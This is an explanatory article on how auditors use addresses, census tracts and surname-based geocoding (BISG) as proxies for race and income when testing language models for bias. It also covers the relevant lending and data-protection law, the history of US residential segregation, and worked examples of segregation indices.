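# Geographic location as a proxy for demographic characteristics in bias audits of language models

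## What a bias audit measures and why location stands in for missing labels

A bias audit of a language model tests whether the model's outputs differ between demographic groups, such as Black and white applicants or richer and poorer ones, in ways that the task does not justify. A language model learns statistical patterns from very large collections of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Banks, employers, public offices and private users now use such models in decisions about people. To compare groups, an auditor needs to know who belongs to each one, but often nobody has recorded this. The records usually do include a location, such as an address, ZIP code, city or country. Race, income and some other traits cluster geographically, in the United States partly because of residential segregation, so auditors often use location instead.

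*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) audited the mortgage decisions of four small open models, using 8,373 real home loan applications from neighborhoods with large minority populations in five US states. Each model received every application twice, once as the lender had recorded it and once with only two lines changed, those giving the neighborhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of its population. Every fact about the applicant, including income, debts and loan amount, stayed the same, and neither version mentioned the applicant's race. Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications from majority-Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when the two lines described a mostly white neighborhood.

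Two prompts that are identical except for one feature, here the description of the neighborhood, form a counterfactual pair. The gap of more than 20 percentage points is a disparity, meaning a difference in average outcome between two groups, whatever its cause. Agarwal and colleagues cite another disparity from federal figures for 2023, in which lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for ordinary home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Taken alone, that gap could reflect differences in income, debt or credit history, although earlier research they cite found that a gap remains after adjusting for those factors. In a counterfactual pair, the applicant is the same in both prompts, so the applicant's finances cannot explain the difference.

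A proxy is a recorded variable used in place of an unrecorded one that it correlates with. A location cue is any part of a prompt or user profile that indicates to the model where a person or thing is, such as a place name, a ZIP code or coordinates.

### Areas, census figures and rank correlation

An auditor can use an address to estimate demographics only after matching it to an area with population counts. In US research, that area is usually a census tract, a statistical area of about 4,000 people. Guidance for the 2020 census, as Palm Beach County relayed it to local participants, called for merging tracts with fewer than 1,200 residents and splitting those with more than 8,000. Tracts are divided into block groups, which generally have between 600 and 3,000 people, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Geographic Terms and Concepts*.

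The Postal Service introduced ZIP codes in 1963 to organize mail, and post offices assign them to delivery routes, some of which consist of a single high-rise building or business. ZIP codes therefore have no boundaries, so the U.S. Census Bureau draws mapped approximations of them, which it describes in *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)*. Its *How can I find data for ZIP Codes on data.census.gov?* explains that demographic figures "by ZIP code" are figures for these approximations. ZIP codes are usually larger and less uniform than tracts, so their averages hide more variation.

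The figures usually come from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau runs continuously and which provides race and income estimates for tracts and block groups. Because the ACS is a sample rather than a full count, its estimates for tiny populations are unreliable, which is one reason to keep tracts from becoming too small. An auditor uses the ACS to find the area composition, the share of residents who belong to each demographic group.

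Auditors still have to decide what counts as, for example, a Black neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues used a threshold of 50% for majority-Black and majority-Hispanic tracts but 30% for Asian-concentrated ones, because Asian Americans are less geographically concentrated. Their white comparison tracts had to be at least 70% white and less than 20% Hispanic. Under these rules, nearly half the residents of a "majority-Black" tract may belong to other groups.

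Some audits compare hundreds of places at once instead of two versions of one file, and these tend to report a rank correlation. The usual measure is Spearman's ρ. The auditor lines up two lists, for instance a model's scores for a set of places and the true population densities of those places, replaces every value with its position in its own list, and computes an ordinary correlation between the positions:

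ρ = cov(R(x), R(y)) / (sd(R(x)) × sd(R(y)))

Here R(x) and R(y) are the ranks, cov is their covariance and sd their standard deviation. A value of 1 means that both lists put the places in the same order, −1 means that the orders are reversed, and 0 means that neither ranking tends to rise or fall with the other. Suppose a model gives four districts, listed from least to most dense, scores of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.5. Then ρ is 1, even though the scores are unevenly spaced. If the model swaps the two middle districts, ρ falls to 0.8.

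*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) uses rank correlation (ρ) because a model's rating of 5.1 or 8.3 has no fixed meaning on a given topic, but the order of its ratings can still be informative. However, ρ ignores the size of the differences between ratings, so a model that gives rich and poor places nearly equal scores can have the same ρ as one that scores them far apart.

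### Why the labels are missing

Demographic labels are missing partly because chat services rarely ask users for their race or income, since they don't need either to answer a question. Administrative data also frequently lack race and ethnicity, and social scientists often have only names and places to work with, as Dasanaike (2026) notes in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*.

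In US lending, demographic labels are missing largely because of the law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, color, sex, religion or national origin (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). Mortgages are the main exception. For loans secured by the applicant's home, lenders must request this information so that regulators can monitor them, which is why the 2023 denial rates by race exist. A lender may also ask as part of a formal self-test of its own compliance, but it must tell applicants that they need not answer. Where this applies, it must also warn them that it will fill in some missing answers by guessing from their appearance or surname.

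Certain small-business loans are due to join the exceptions. The CFPB's revised rule took effect on June 30, 2026, and requires compliance from January 1, 2028, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB finalizes revised 1071 rule* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* explains that lenders will first report the data in 2029 and that the final version omits the finer race and ethnicity categories. The prohibition still applies to most credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The same regulation generally lets creditors request other information, and they routinely have an address.

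European law has a wider prohibition. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious belief or health, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The notes to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* reproduce the GDPR's list of special categories and its examples of personal data in general. Location appears only among the general examples, and income is not a special category. A company in Europe can therefore lawfully hold a customer's postcode for many purposes for which it could not hold the customer's ethnicity.

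In July 2026, legislators widened the AI Act's exception for bias testing. The original Article 10(5) allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems (the developers who put them on the market) to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers (the organizations that use a system) and to the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that harmful bias can also arise outside the high-risk category or through a deployer's own actions. They gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licenses.

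The Commission had wanted to relax the test from strict necessity to simple necessity, but Parliament and Council restored the stricter wording, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Anyone relying on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, cannot do the job effectively;
- technical limits restrict re-use, and the data have state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymization;
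- only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the holder deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the processing records explain why the data were strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The extension to other systems creates no duty to test for bias. The exception is therefore broader than before but still narrow, and it seems unlikely to end the use of proxies. If an auditor can answer the question with area averages, it is hard to claim that ethnic data were strictly necessary. The bar on access by other parties also looks like an obstacle for outside auditors, who would need the company's labels to check its work. Using location does not fully avoid the law either, because a table that assigns each customer a probable ethnicity from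 an address may itself count as data revealing ethnic origin, in which case Article 9 applies again.

France goes further than the GDPR. On November 15, 2007, the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may not be based on people's ethnic origin or race. CNIL's *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025), the French data protection authority's guidance on workplace diversity surveys, applies the ruling in sample questions. An employer may not ask "What is your racial origin?" or offer a list of ethnic groups. It may ask where employees were born, what nationality they had at birth, and how they think others perceive them. Dasanaike describes France as prohibiting the collection of racial and ethnic data entirely, which is broader than the CNIL guidance, because CNIL allows questions about birthplace and perception.

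In practice, French statisticians rely on place of birth instead of place of residence. Since 2025 the national census has included a question about where a person's parents were born. One aim is to show the diversity of origins at the local level, according to *Dossier presse Recensement 2025* (2025) from Insee, the national statistics office. The question is optional. About 80% of people answered it in its first year, according to The Connexion's *French census criticised for question on parental birthplace* (2026), although unions and human rights groups called it dangerous and urged people to leave it blank.

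More precise location data can serve as a better demographic proxy, but it also makes people less anonymous. CNIL tells employers who want an anonymous survey not to collect postal addresses, because an address identifies the respondent.

### Two senses of "proxy"

Writers on bias audits use the word "proxy" for two different things. An auditor may use location as a measuring tool, to estimate who is affected by a model's decisions. The model may also use location as a substitute for race, which an audit may or may not detect.

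A card issuer that lets a model set credit limits may have its customers' addresses but not their race. An auditor could group the customers by census tract and compare average limits between mostly Black and mostly white tracts. Alternatively, the auditor could combine address with surname using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Both methods work even if the issuer never put addresses in the prompt. The tract comparison can show only that average limits differ between the two sets of tracts, and the difference could come from incomes, debts or the names on the applications.

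A stronger claim is that the model uses location as a proxy for race, meaning that its output changes with the place because of the place's racial associations. Such associations are at least available to models. Dasanaike found that recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash, can often classify US voters by race from a name and a county, though the name contributed most. But a model may also respond to a place for reasons unrelated to race, such as flood risk or local house prices, and an auditor has to rule these out.

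Agarwal and colleagues paired each minority tract with a white tract in the same metropolitan area and at a similar income level, so the two versions of the prompt differed mainly in minority share. The results are good evidence that the models reacted to neighborhood composition. They are weaker evidence that the models would infer race from an address, because the prompt stated the minority percentage outright.

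That study used location mainly because a realistic loan file gives an underwriting model facts about the property's neighborhood but not the applicant's race. Missing labels were not the main reason, since US mortgage records include applicants' race and an auditor who writes the prompts could state it, as earlier audits of mortgage decisions had done. The results therefore concern applications from minority neighborhoods, and some of those applicants will have been white.

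### Where location enters an audit

Location can enter at four different points, and the point of entry decides what the auditor compares.

| Location enters as | Example | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| The thing judged | A model rates places around the world for the attractiveness or intelligence of their residents | Ratings of richer and poorer places |
| A fact about an applicant | A loan file describes the neighborhood of the home | Decisions on two versions of the same file |
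| The model's recommendation | A user asks a chatbot where to look for an apartment | The composition of the areas that the model suggests to different users |
| The origin of a text | A model processes posts written in different cities | The model's performance on text from each place |

Manvi and colleagues audit how models treat places, and they regard geography as a way to study many social groups at once, since culture, race, language, religion and wealth all vary by location. No individual appears in such an audit, so it doesn't need personal labels. In an audit that uses an applicant's file, the auditor can change the location at will, which makes this the natural setting for testing whether a model uses place as a substitute for race. When a model recommends a place, the location is the output, and the auditor needs census figures to describe what the model has suggested. Audits of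 text that real people wrote in a particular place depend most heavily on location as a proxy. The writers' race and income are usually unknown, so the auditor has to estimate them from the population of the place, which may differ a good deal from the people there who write online.

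## Why demographic traits cluster in space, and which ones do

Location can substitute for a missing demographic label only if people who share the trait tend to live near one another. In American cities, race clusters strongly, income less so, and sex hardly at all. The causes of clustering also matter to an auditor, because whatever concentrated a group in certain neighborhoods usually affected house prices, schools and credit there too.

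### Prices, law and exclusion

Housing costs sort people by income even when nobody intends it. Richer households outbid others for homes near good schools and parks, and everyone else looks where rents are lower. The Minneapolis Fed's *American neighborhoods are segregated by income* describes a feedback loop in which college graduates' wages rise faster than other workers', better-paid parents buy into neighborhoods they expect to help their children, and those children later earn more themselves. Earlier research reviewed in Landis's *Good and Bad News About Income Inequality in Urban America* (2023) found that the choices of richer households did more to increase income segregation than those of poorer ones. Local rules add to the effect. Carlson, Logan and Won point out in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020* that many suburbs restrict apartment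 buildings, which shuts out people who could afford a flat there but not a house.

Sorting by income also separates races to some extent, since the median Black household in 2021 had 65% of the income of the median white one. Mikulas, Beck and Besbris (2024) followed 398 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2019 and found that rising home prices predicted rising racial segregation years later. But prices cannot fully explain segregation. Logan and Stults (2021) observe in *Metropolitan Segregation* that it has declined only slowly, even though a growing Black middle class can afford many neighborhoods where few Black people live.

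Much of the remaining clustering comes from deliberate exclusion. Baltimore, Atlanta, Louisville and other cities passed racial zoning laws in the 1910s (Fishback, LaVoice et al., 2023, *The HOLC Maps*). After the Supreme Court struck down Louisville's law in 1917, many neighborhoods wrote racial restrictions into property deeds instead, which survived court challenges until 1948. In 1924, the national realtors' association told its members never to bring into a neighborhood people whose race or nationality would lower property values. Black Southerners who moved to northern industrial cities had to crowd into the few districts open to them, which expanded as white residents left the adjacent streets.

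Congress banned housing discrimination in 1968, but according to Logan and Stults, enforcement still depends largely on home seekers who can document discrimination and sue without official help. They also report that studies of renters and buyers continue to find that minority applicants are treated worse than comparable white ones.

### How much the redlining maps caused

The lending-risk maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) are the best-known official contribution to segregation, and the most disputed. HOLC, a federal agency that refinanced troubled mortgages during the Depression, mapped 239 cities between 1935 and 1940. It graded neighborhoods from A (green) to D (red), and its appraisers treated the presence of Black residents as a lending risk. "Redlining", the refusal of credit because of where a home is, probably takes its name from these maps.

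Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, compared people living within a quarter of a mile on either side of the lines between C and D areas. In 1930, before the maps existed, the Black share of the population was 6.2 percentage points higher on the D side, so a simple comparison would have attributed to the maps differences that the appraisers had only recorded. The three economists therefore laid grids over the same cities to create comparison boundaries that HOLC never drew, and gave most weight to those that resembled the real ones before 1930. By 1970 the gap had grown to 11.3 points along the real boundaries, while it had shrunk from 5.3 points to about zero along the comparison boundaries. From these two changes, they estimated the effect of the lower grade at 11.1 points in 1970, falling to about 2 points by 2010.

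More than half of that 1970 estimate comes from the gap closing along the comparison lines, so the estimate depends on how well those lines matched the real boundaries. A separate test that doesn't use the comparison lines looks at real boundaries that seemed arbitrary, as if HOLC's agents had drawn them only to close off a shape on the map. The racial gap across these boundaries was under 1 point in 1930 and 9.1 points in 1970, which supports the main result. For whole neighborhoods, Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps could account for 15 to 30% of the difference in Black population share between D and C areas from 1950 to 1980.

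Fishback and colleagues asked why Black neighborhoods received the lowest grade, D. They matched almost 300,000 addresses in large northern cities to the 1930 and 1940 censuses. Over 95% of Black homeowners lived in D areas, yet 92% of the homeowners in those areas were white. House prices in 1930 dropped by 9% at the boundary from C to D areas, so the lines followed economic differences that already existed. Most Black families lived deep inside districts that met HOLC's criteria for high risk anyway. Racial bias in drawing the maps can therefore explain at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas.

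The two sets of percentages measure different things. Fishback and colleagues estimate how far bias determined where the lines were drawn in the 1930s, and Aaronson and colleagues estimate what happened around the lines afterward. The disagreement is over whether lenders used the maps. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the maps had little effect on where either HOLC or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, did business. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) summarizes the evidence, which comes from over 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. HOLC had made 90% of its loans before it began mapping, and it lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. The FHA avoided Black borrowers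 and inner-city districts from its first day, using its own methods. In Baltimore it insured loans to only 25 Black households between 1935 and 1940.

That is strong evidence about the two agencies and weaker evidence about private banks. Aaronson and colleagues note that thousands of local brokers and appraisers helped make the maps, but concede that nobody is likely to learn how much lenders consulted the maps.

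Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, reach a conclusion between these two positions. HOLC mapped only cities of more than 40,000 people, so they trained an algorithm to draw the maps that smaller cities would have received, then compared mapped neighborhoods with unmapped ones predicted to have the same grade. In 1940, mapped D areas had lower property values and a moderately larger share of Black residents than their unmapped counterparts. The effect on property values lasted until the early 1980s, and they detect none today. The American Sociological Association's *New Deal Housing Programs Dramatically Increased Contemporary Segregation* describes research by the sociologist Jacob Faber that found a longer-lasting effect. In 2010, Black residents of cities that HOLC had appraised were still more isolated from white residents than Black residents elsewhere.

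The timing suggests that the HOLC maps deepened existing segregation. Carlson and colleagues measure Black-white segregation with Theil's H, which is 0 when every neighborhood has the same racial mix as the metropolitan area and 1 when no neighborhood is mixed. The average rose from 0.22 in 1900 to 0.49 in 1930, before HOLC existed, and peaked at 0.74 in 1960.

### Relatives, preferences and Schelling's model

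Migrants often settle near relatives or people from their hometown, because these contacts can offer a room, a lead on a job and help in a familiar language. Enclaves then grow with each arrival. In San Jose, California, the average Asian resident lived in a tract that was 10% Asian in 1980 and 51% Asian in 2020. Logan and Stults report that Hispanic and Asian Americans who gain education, learn English or stay longer in the country tend to move out of enclaves, and that this is much less true of Black Americans. An address is therefore probably a better clue to ethnicity for a recent immigrant than for that person's grandchildren.

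Even mild preferences about neighbors can also separate groups, as the economist Thomas Schelling showed in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). His best-known model is a checkerboard with two kinds of household and some empty squares. A household stays where it is if enough of its neighbors in the eight surrounding squares are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to an empty square where enough of them are.

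Suppose that every household wants more than a third of its neighbors to be of its own kind, so each would accept being in a local minority. On a board where the two kinds alternate, a household in the middle has four neighbors of its own kind, on the diagonals, and four of the other kind, so it stays. If two of its own kind leave, it has two out of six, which is exactly a third, so it moves. Its two remaining like neighbors then have one fewer of their own kind nearby, which may push them below the minimum. Where it settles, it lowers the share of the other kind, so some of those households may want to leave too. One move can set off several more, and the moves usually stop only after large clusters have formed. In the version of this model that comes with the NetLogo simulation software, households that want 30% similar neighbors end up with around 70% on average.

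In the model, mild preferences are enough to produce separation. But it leaves out prices, landlords and laws, which can all produce the same pattern, so a clustered city is not evidence that preferences caused the clustering. The model also assumes that both groups have the same preferences and freedom to move. In the United States, however, Logan and Stults note that white households rarely move into minority neighborhoods, and that integration mostly happens when minority households move into white ones, which too often leads white residents to leave. Hynsjö and Perdoni add that there is little empirical support for Black self-segregation as a cause of residential segregation.

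### Two ways to measure clustering

Researchers distinguish between evenness, meaning how similarly two groups spread across a city, and exposure, meaning how likely their members are to meet, as *Evaluating Racialized Economic Segregation in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2023) explains. The usual measure of evenness is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |a_i/A − b_i/B|

Here a_i and b_i are the numbers of people from the two groups in tract i, and A and B are the groups' citywide totals. D is 0 if both groups are spread across the tracts in the same proportions and 1 if they never share a tract.

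Take a city of four tracts with 1,000 people each, where 1,000 residents belong to group A and 3,000 to group B.

| Tract | Group A | Group B | Share of all A | Share of all B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 0.800 | 0.067 | 0.733 |
| 2 | 100 | 900 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 50 | 950 | 0.050 | 0.317 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 50 | 950 | 0.050 | 0.317 | 0.267 |

The differences add up to 1.467, and D is half of that, or 0.73. So 73% of group A would have to move for the two groups to be evenly spread. The share of group A living where the group is overrepresented is a different figure, 80% here, although Logan and Stults at one point describe D that way.

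The isolation index measures exposure. It is the share of group A in the tract where the average member of group A lives:

Isolation = Σ (a_i/A) × (a_i/t_i)

where t_i is the total population of tract i. In the example this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 2 × (0.05 × 0.05), or 0.66. If group A were evenly spread, it would be 0.25, the group's share of the city.

Suppose an auditor labels everyone in a tract with its majority group. The labels are correct for 800 people in tract 1 and 2,800 in the other three, or 90% of the city, compared with 75% if the auditor labeled everyone as group B. But they are wrong for all 200 members of group A who live outside tract 1 and for the 200 members of group B who live in it. If the members of group A in mostly-B tracts have different incomes or get different treatment from a model, the audit will not detect it.

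Both indices also depend on the size of the areas, since large areas hide separation within them.

### Race and income in the United States

Logan and Stults calculated both indices for US metropolitan areas from census tracts. The table gives them on a scale from 0 to 100, as averages weighted by the size of each group.

| Group | Dissimilarity from white residents, 1980 | 2020 | Isolation, 1980 | 2020 |
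|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 72.7 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 40.8 |
| Hispanic | 50.2 | 45.3 | 38.2 | 44.6 |
| Asian | 40.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 |

Black-white separation has fallen in every decade since 1980 but is still higher than Hispanic-white or Asian-white separation. Hispanic and Asian residents are spread across census tracts almost as unevenly as they were 40 years ago, and their isolation has increased because both populations have grown. The average white resident lived in a tract that was 88% white in 1980 and 69% white in 2020.

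An auditor cannot reliably guess many people's race from the tract they live in. The average Black resident's tract is 41% Black and 34% white. The average Asian resident's tract is 25% Asian and 44% white, so a majority rule would label many Asian Americans as white. Agarwal and colleagues faced this problem when they lowered their threshold for Asian-concentrated tracts to 30%.

Segregation also varies widely around these averages. Black-white dissimilarity in 2020 was 76.6 in Newark and 74.5 in Detroit, but 37.4 in Las Vegas. How much an address reveals about whether a resident is Black also depends on the Black share of the city's population. Los Angeles has higher dissimilarity than Jackson, Mississippi (59.7 against 54.9), but the average Black resident lives in a tract that is 24% Black in Los Angeles and 67% Black in Jackson, because Black people make up a much larger share of Jackson's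 population. An auditor who wants to know how well tracts will identify a group should look at isolation as well as dissimilarity.

Town names have become more informative about residents' race. Carlson and colleagues split Black-white segregation into the part between neighborhoods of the same city or suburb and the part between whole places. Until 1950, segregation within central cities made up more than 85% of the total. By 2020, differences between central cities and their suburbs accounted for 16%, and differences among suburbs for another 33%. The municipality's name alone therefore now captures nearly half of the segregation. Total segregation has fallen considerably since its peak, to 0.39 on Theil's H in 2020.

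Income is harder to track. The 2020 census did not ask about it, so researchers rely on the American Community Survey, and they disagree about the trend. Landis studied 73 large urban counties with 38% of the US population and found that income segregation declined between 2000 and 2020. Brown University's *Income Segregation*, based on work by John Logan and others, reports that income segregation in the 95 largest metropolitan regions rose during the 1980s and then stayed mostly stable through 2012–16. *It is Surprisingly Difficult to Measure Income Segregation* (Leung-Gagné and Reardon, 2022) found a sharp rise between 2000 and 2005–09, followed by a decline through 2019.

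Part of the disagreement comes from sampling. Leung-Gagné and Reardon define segregation as the share of income variation that lies between neighborhoods, and identify three errors in the usual estimates. Small samples make neighborhood averages differ by chance, which exaggerates segregation. People misreport their incomes, which makes each neighborhood look more mixed than it is. The ACS also pools five years of answers for each tract, so changes in a neighborhood's average over those years count as variation within it. After correcting for all three errors, they put segregation about 50% higher than earlier estimates. None of the three sources finds that income segregation is still rising.

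Race generally separates Americans more than income does. Logan concluded this from the 2020 census (Brown University, 2021), and *American cities are defined by isolated rings and pockets* (2024) found the same in larger cities. *Mobility and Transit Segregation in Urban Spaces* (2023) compared racial and economic segregation across the block groups of 16 US cities and found a positive correlation in every one, weaker in Dallas and stronger in New Orleans. A disparity between mostly Black and mostly white tracts is therefore usually also a disparity between poorer and richer ones. In Chicago, race also overlaps with recorded crime.

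### Traits that location cannot stand in for

Location is nearly useless as a proxy for sex. Most men and women share households, and families have sons and daughters in similar numbers wherever they live. If one tract of 1,000 people is 52% female and another is 48% female, the dissimilarity index (D) is 0.04, and guessing the majority sex in each tract is right for 52% of residents. Places such as prisons and military barracks are exceptions. An auditor can't infer how a model treats women from a difference in how it treats two ordinary neighborhoods.

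Age clusters weakly. Students gather near universities, and US law lets some developments reserve their homes for people aged 55 or over, so a few addresses are strong evidence of a resident's age. But in most neighborhoods, children, parents and older people live on the same streets. Disability is somewhat more common where residents are older or poorer, and care homes house many disabled people in a few buildings, but in an ordinary tract most residents have no disability. An auditor who labeled each tract by its majority would therefore identify almost no disabled people. For age and disability, an auditor needs to ask people directly or state the trait in the prompt.

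### Cities and countries outside the United States

Elsewhere, an address may reveal a trait other than race. In Belfast, many districts are mainly Catholic or mainly Protestant, so a street name can indicate religious background while revealing little about race. In India's seven largest cities, Trina Vithayathil and Gayatri Singh found more residential segregation by caste than by socioeconomic status (*Spaces of Discrimination*, 2012). Indian censuses since independence have separately counted only the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups with special legal protection, so auditors have had no official figures for other castes. In many western European cities, the main division is between people with and without a migrant background. Immigrants from several countries often share a district there, so an address gives little indication of which country a resident's family came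 from.

Government policy can also keep clustering low. Since 1989, Singapore has capped the share of each main ethnic group in every public housing block and neighborhood, and most Singaporeans live in public housing. A method that works on Detroit addresses would identify few Malay or Indian residents in Singapore.

A country name is a much coarser cue than an address. It can suggest a language and a rough level of income, because average incomes differ widely between countries. How much it reveals about ethnicity depends on the country. Guessing the largest group would be right for nearly everyone in Japan, but no ethnic group forms a majority in Nigeria. In the United Arab Emirates most residents are foreigners, so even nationality is hard to infer from where someone lives.

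Audits that compare countries can find that a model serves people in poorer countries less well than those in richer ones. But they cannot separate the effect of income from the effects of language, religion or the amount of text written about each country unless the auditor controls for these. They also cannot show how the model treats different groups within a country, such as Hausa and Igbo Nigerians, because the prompt names only the country.

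## Estimating a person's demographics from where they live

An auditor can estimate a person's race from their address, for example when a card issuer's file lists customers' street addresses but not their race. Geocoding software matches a customer's address to a street map and returns a latitude and longitude. Mapping software then finds the census tract that contains that point, and the auditor looks up the tract's racial composition in the census or the American Community Survey (ACS). If 80% of the tract's residents are Black, the customer has an estimated 80% probability of being Black, as does everyone else in the tract.

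This estimate uses only the customer's address. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, measured how much accuracy is lost this way, using voter rolls from Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race. For each combination of surname and county, they compared the predicted racial mix with the true one. One of their measures adds up the differences across racial groups, giving 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for a completely wrong one. In Florida in 2020, it averaged 0.69 using only the county, 0.25 using only the surname and 0.18 using both. Tracts are more uniform than counties, so a tract alone should do better than 0.69. In western North Carolina, the county was more accurate than the surname (0.20 against 0.34), probably because most voters there are white and guessing the majority is usually right.

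### Adding the surname

BISG combines the two clues with Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(group | place) / P(group)

The vertical bar means "given". P(group | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, P(group | place) is the group's share of the tract's population, and P(group) is its share of the whole population. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the auditor calculates the right-hand side for every group, then divides each result by the sum of the results to make the probabilities add up to 1.

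Take a population with two groups that is 15% Black, and a surname whose bearers are 40% Black.

| | Tract that is 80% Black | Tract that is 5% Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.40 × 0.80 / 0.15 = 2.133 | 0.40 × 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.133 |
| Not Black | 0.60 × 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.141 | 0.60 × 0.95 / 0.85 = 0.671 |
| Probability of being Black | 2.133 / 2.275 = 94% | 0.133 / 0.804 = 17% |

The same surname multiplies the odds of being Black by about 3.8 in both columns, from 4:1 to about 15:1 in the first tract and from 1:19 to about 1:5 in the second. The formula divides by P(group) because the surname and tract figures both already reflect the group's share of the population. Omitting the division would count that share twice and give probabilities of 73% and 3%.

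The surname figures come from the census. In April 2026 the Census Bureau released tables from the 2020 count covering about 157,000 surnames that at least 100 people share. Some surnames strongly indicate ethnicity. For example, 91% of people named Garcia are Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). Hispanic surnames are also more concentrated. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) shows that the ten most common surnames in each group cover 14.2% of Hispanic Americans and 4.4% of white Americans. Black and white Americans share many surnames, such as Johnson and Brown, so BISG depends more heavily on the tract for them.

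Health researchers developed BISG to study disparities in care, and US regulators later adopted it for lending. The CFPB and the Justice Department relied partly on it for a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Financial. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that critics questioned whether such estimates could support actions with such large consequences. Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers nevertheless propose using the same kind of estimate.

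### When surname and place are not independent

The formula is exact only if surname and place are independent within each group. Among Asian Americans, for example, the proportion named Kim would have to be the same in every tract. But relatives often live near one another, and so do people whose families came from the same country. Greengard and Gelman contrast Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, with Manhattan, where an Asian resident is far more likely to have a Chinese surname. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, give the example of Santos, which may be a common Hispanic name in one area and a common Brazilian name in another, where the bearers would be Brazilian Americans, whom the census classifies as non-Hispanic white.

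To isolate the effect of the independence assumption, Greengard and Gelman calculated every input to BISG from the same voter roll on which they tested it. The shares by surname, by county and for the state were therefore exact, so any errors came from the assumption. For Florida as a whole, the errors were small, with an undercount of 2.1% for Black voters and an overcount of 1.9% for Hispanic voters. They were much larger in individual counties. BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. It underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. The undercounts of Hispanic voters were mostly in counties where few of them live, so they barely affected the state total.

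Their correction adds two facts that BISG doesn't use: the number of voters with each surname in each county, from the voter roll, and the racial makeup of the state's voters, from a Census Bureau survey. They fit the estimates to these totals by a procedure called raking. If BISG's estimates imply 200,000 Asian voters in a state and the survey indicates 250,000, raking multiplies every estimate for Asian voters by 1.25 and adjusts the other groups in the same way. Afterward, the estimates for people named Lee in a county may no longer add up to the number of Lees on the roll there, so raking rescales those too. The two adjustments alternate until the estimates match both sets of totals.

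In a test with ordinary census inputs, raking reduced the average error in the 2020 county estimates from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. Raking forces the state totals to be correct, so only the county estimates are evidence of its accuracy. An auditor of a chatbot or a card issuer would find the method harder to use because it needs reliable racial totals for the company's customers, which nobody publishes.

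### First names, rare names and empty blocks

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds first names to BISG. It multiplies the BISG expression by P(group | first name) and divides by P(group) again. This assumes that, within each group, first names are also independent of surname and place. First names help separate groups that share surnames, but most applications have left them out because the Census Bureau published no table of first names by race until the April 2026 release.

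Roughly 10% of Americans have a surname too rare for the census table. Standard BISG assigns them the national racial mix instead, so P(group | surname) equals P(group), the two cancel, and the estimate depends only on the tract's composition. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) reports that 16 to 18% of Asian voters in Florida and North Carolina had unlisted surnames, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters. To estimate the racial distributions of rare names, Dasanaike and Imai used text embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers so that similar names have similar numbers. They trained a neural network on names with known distributions and applied it to the rare ones. The best version was trained on the full names of two million voters in four other Southern states. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut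 the average error in a tract's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Among all the state's voters, the error fell only from 4.5 to 4.0 points.

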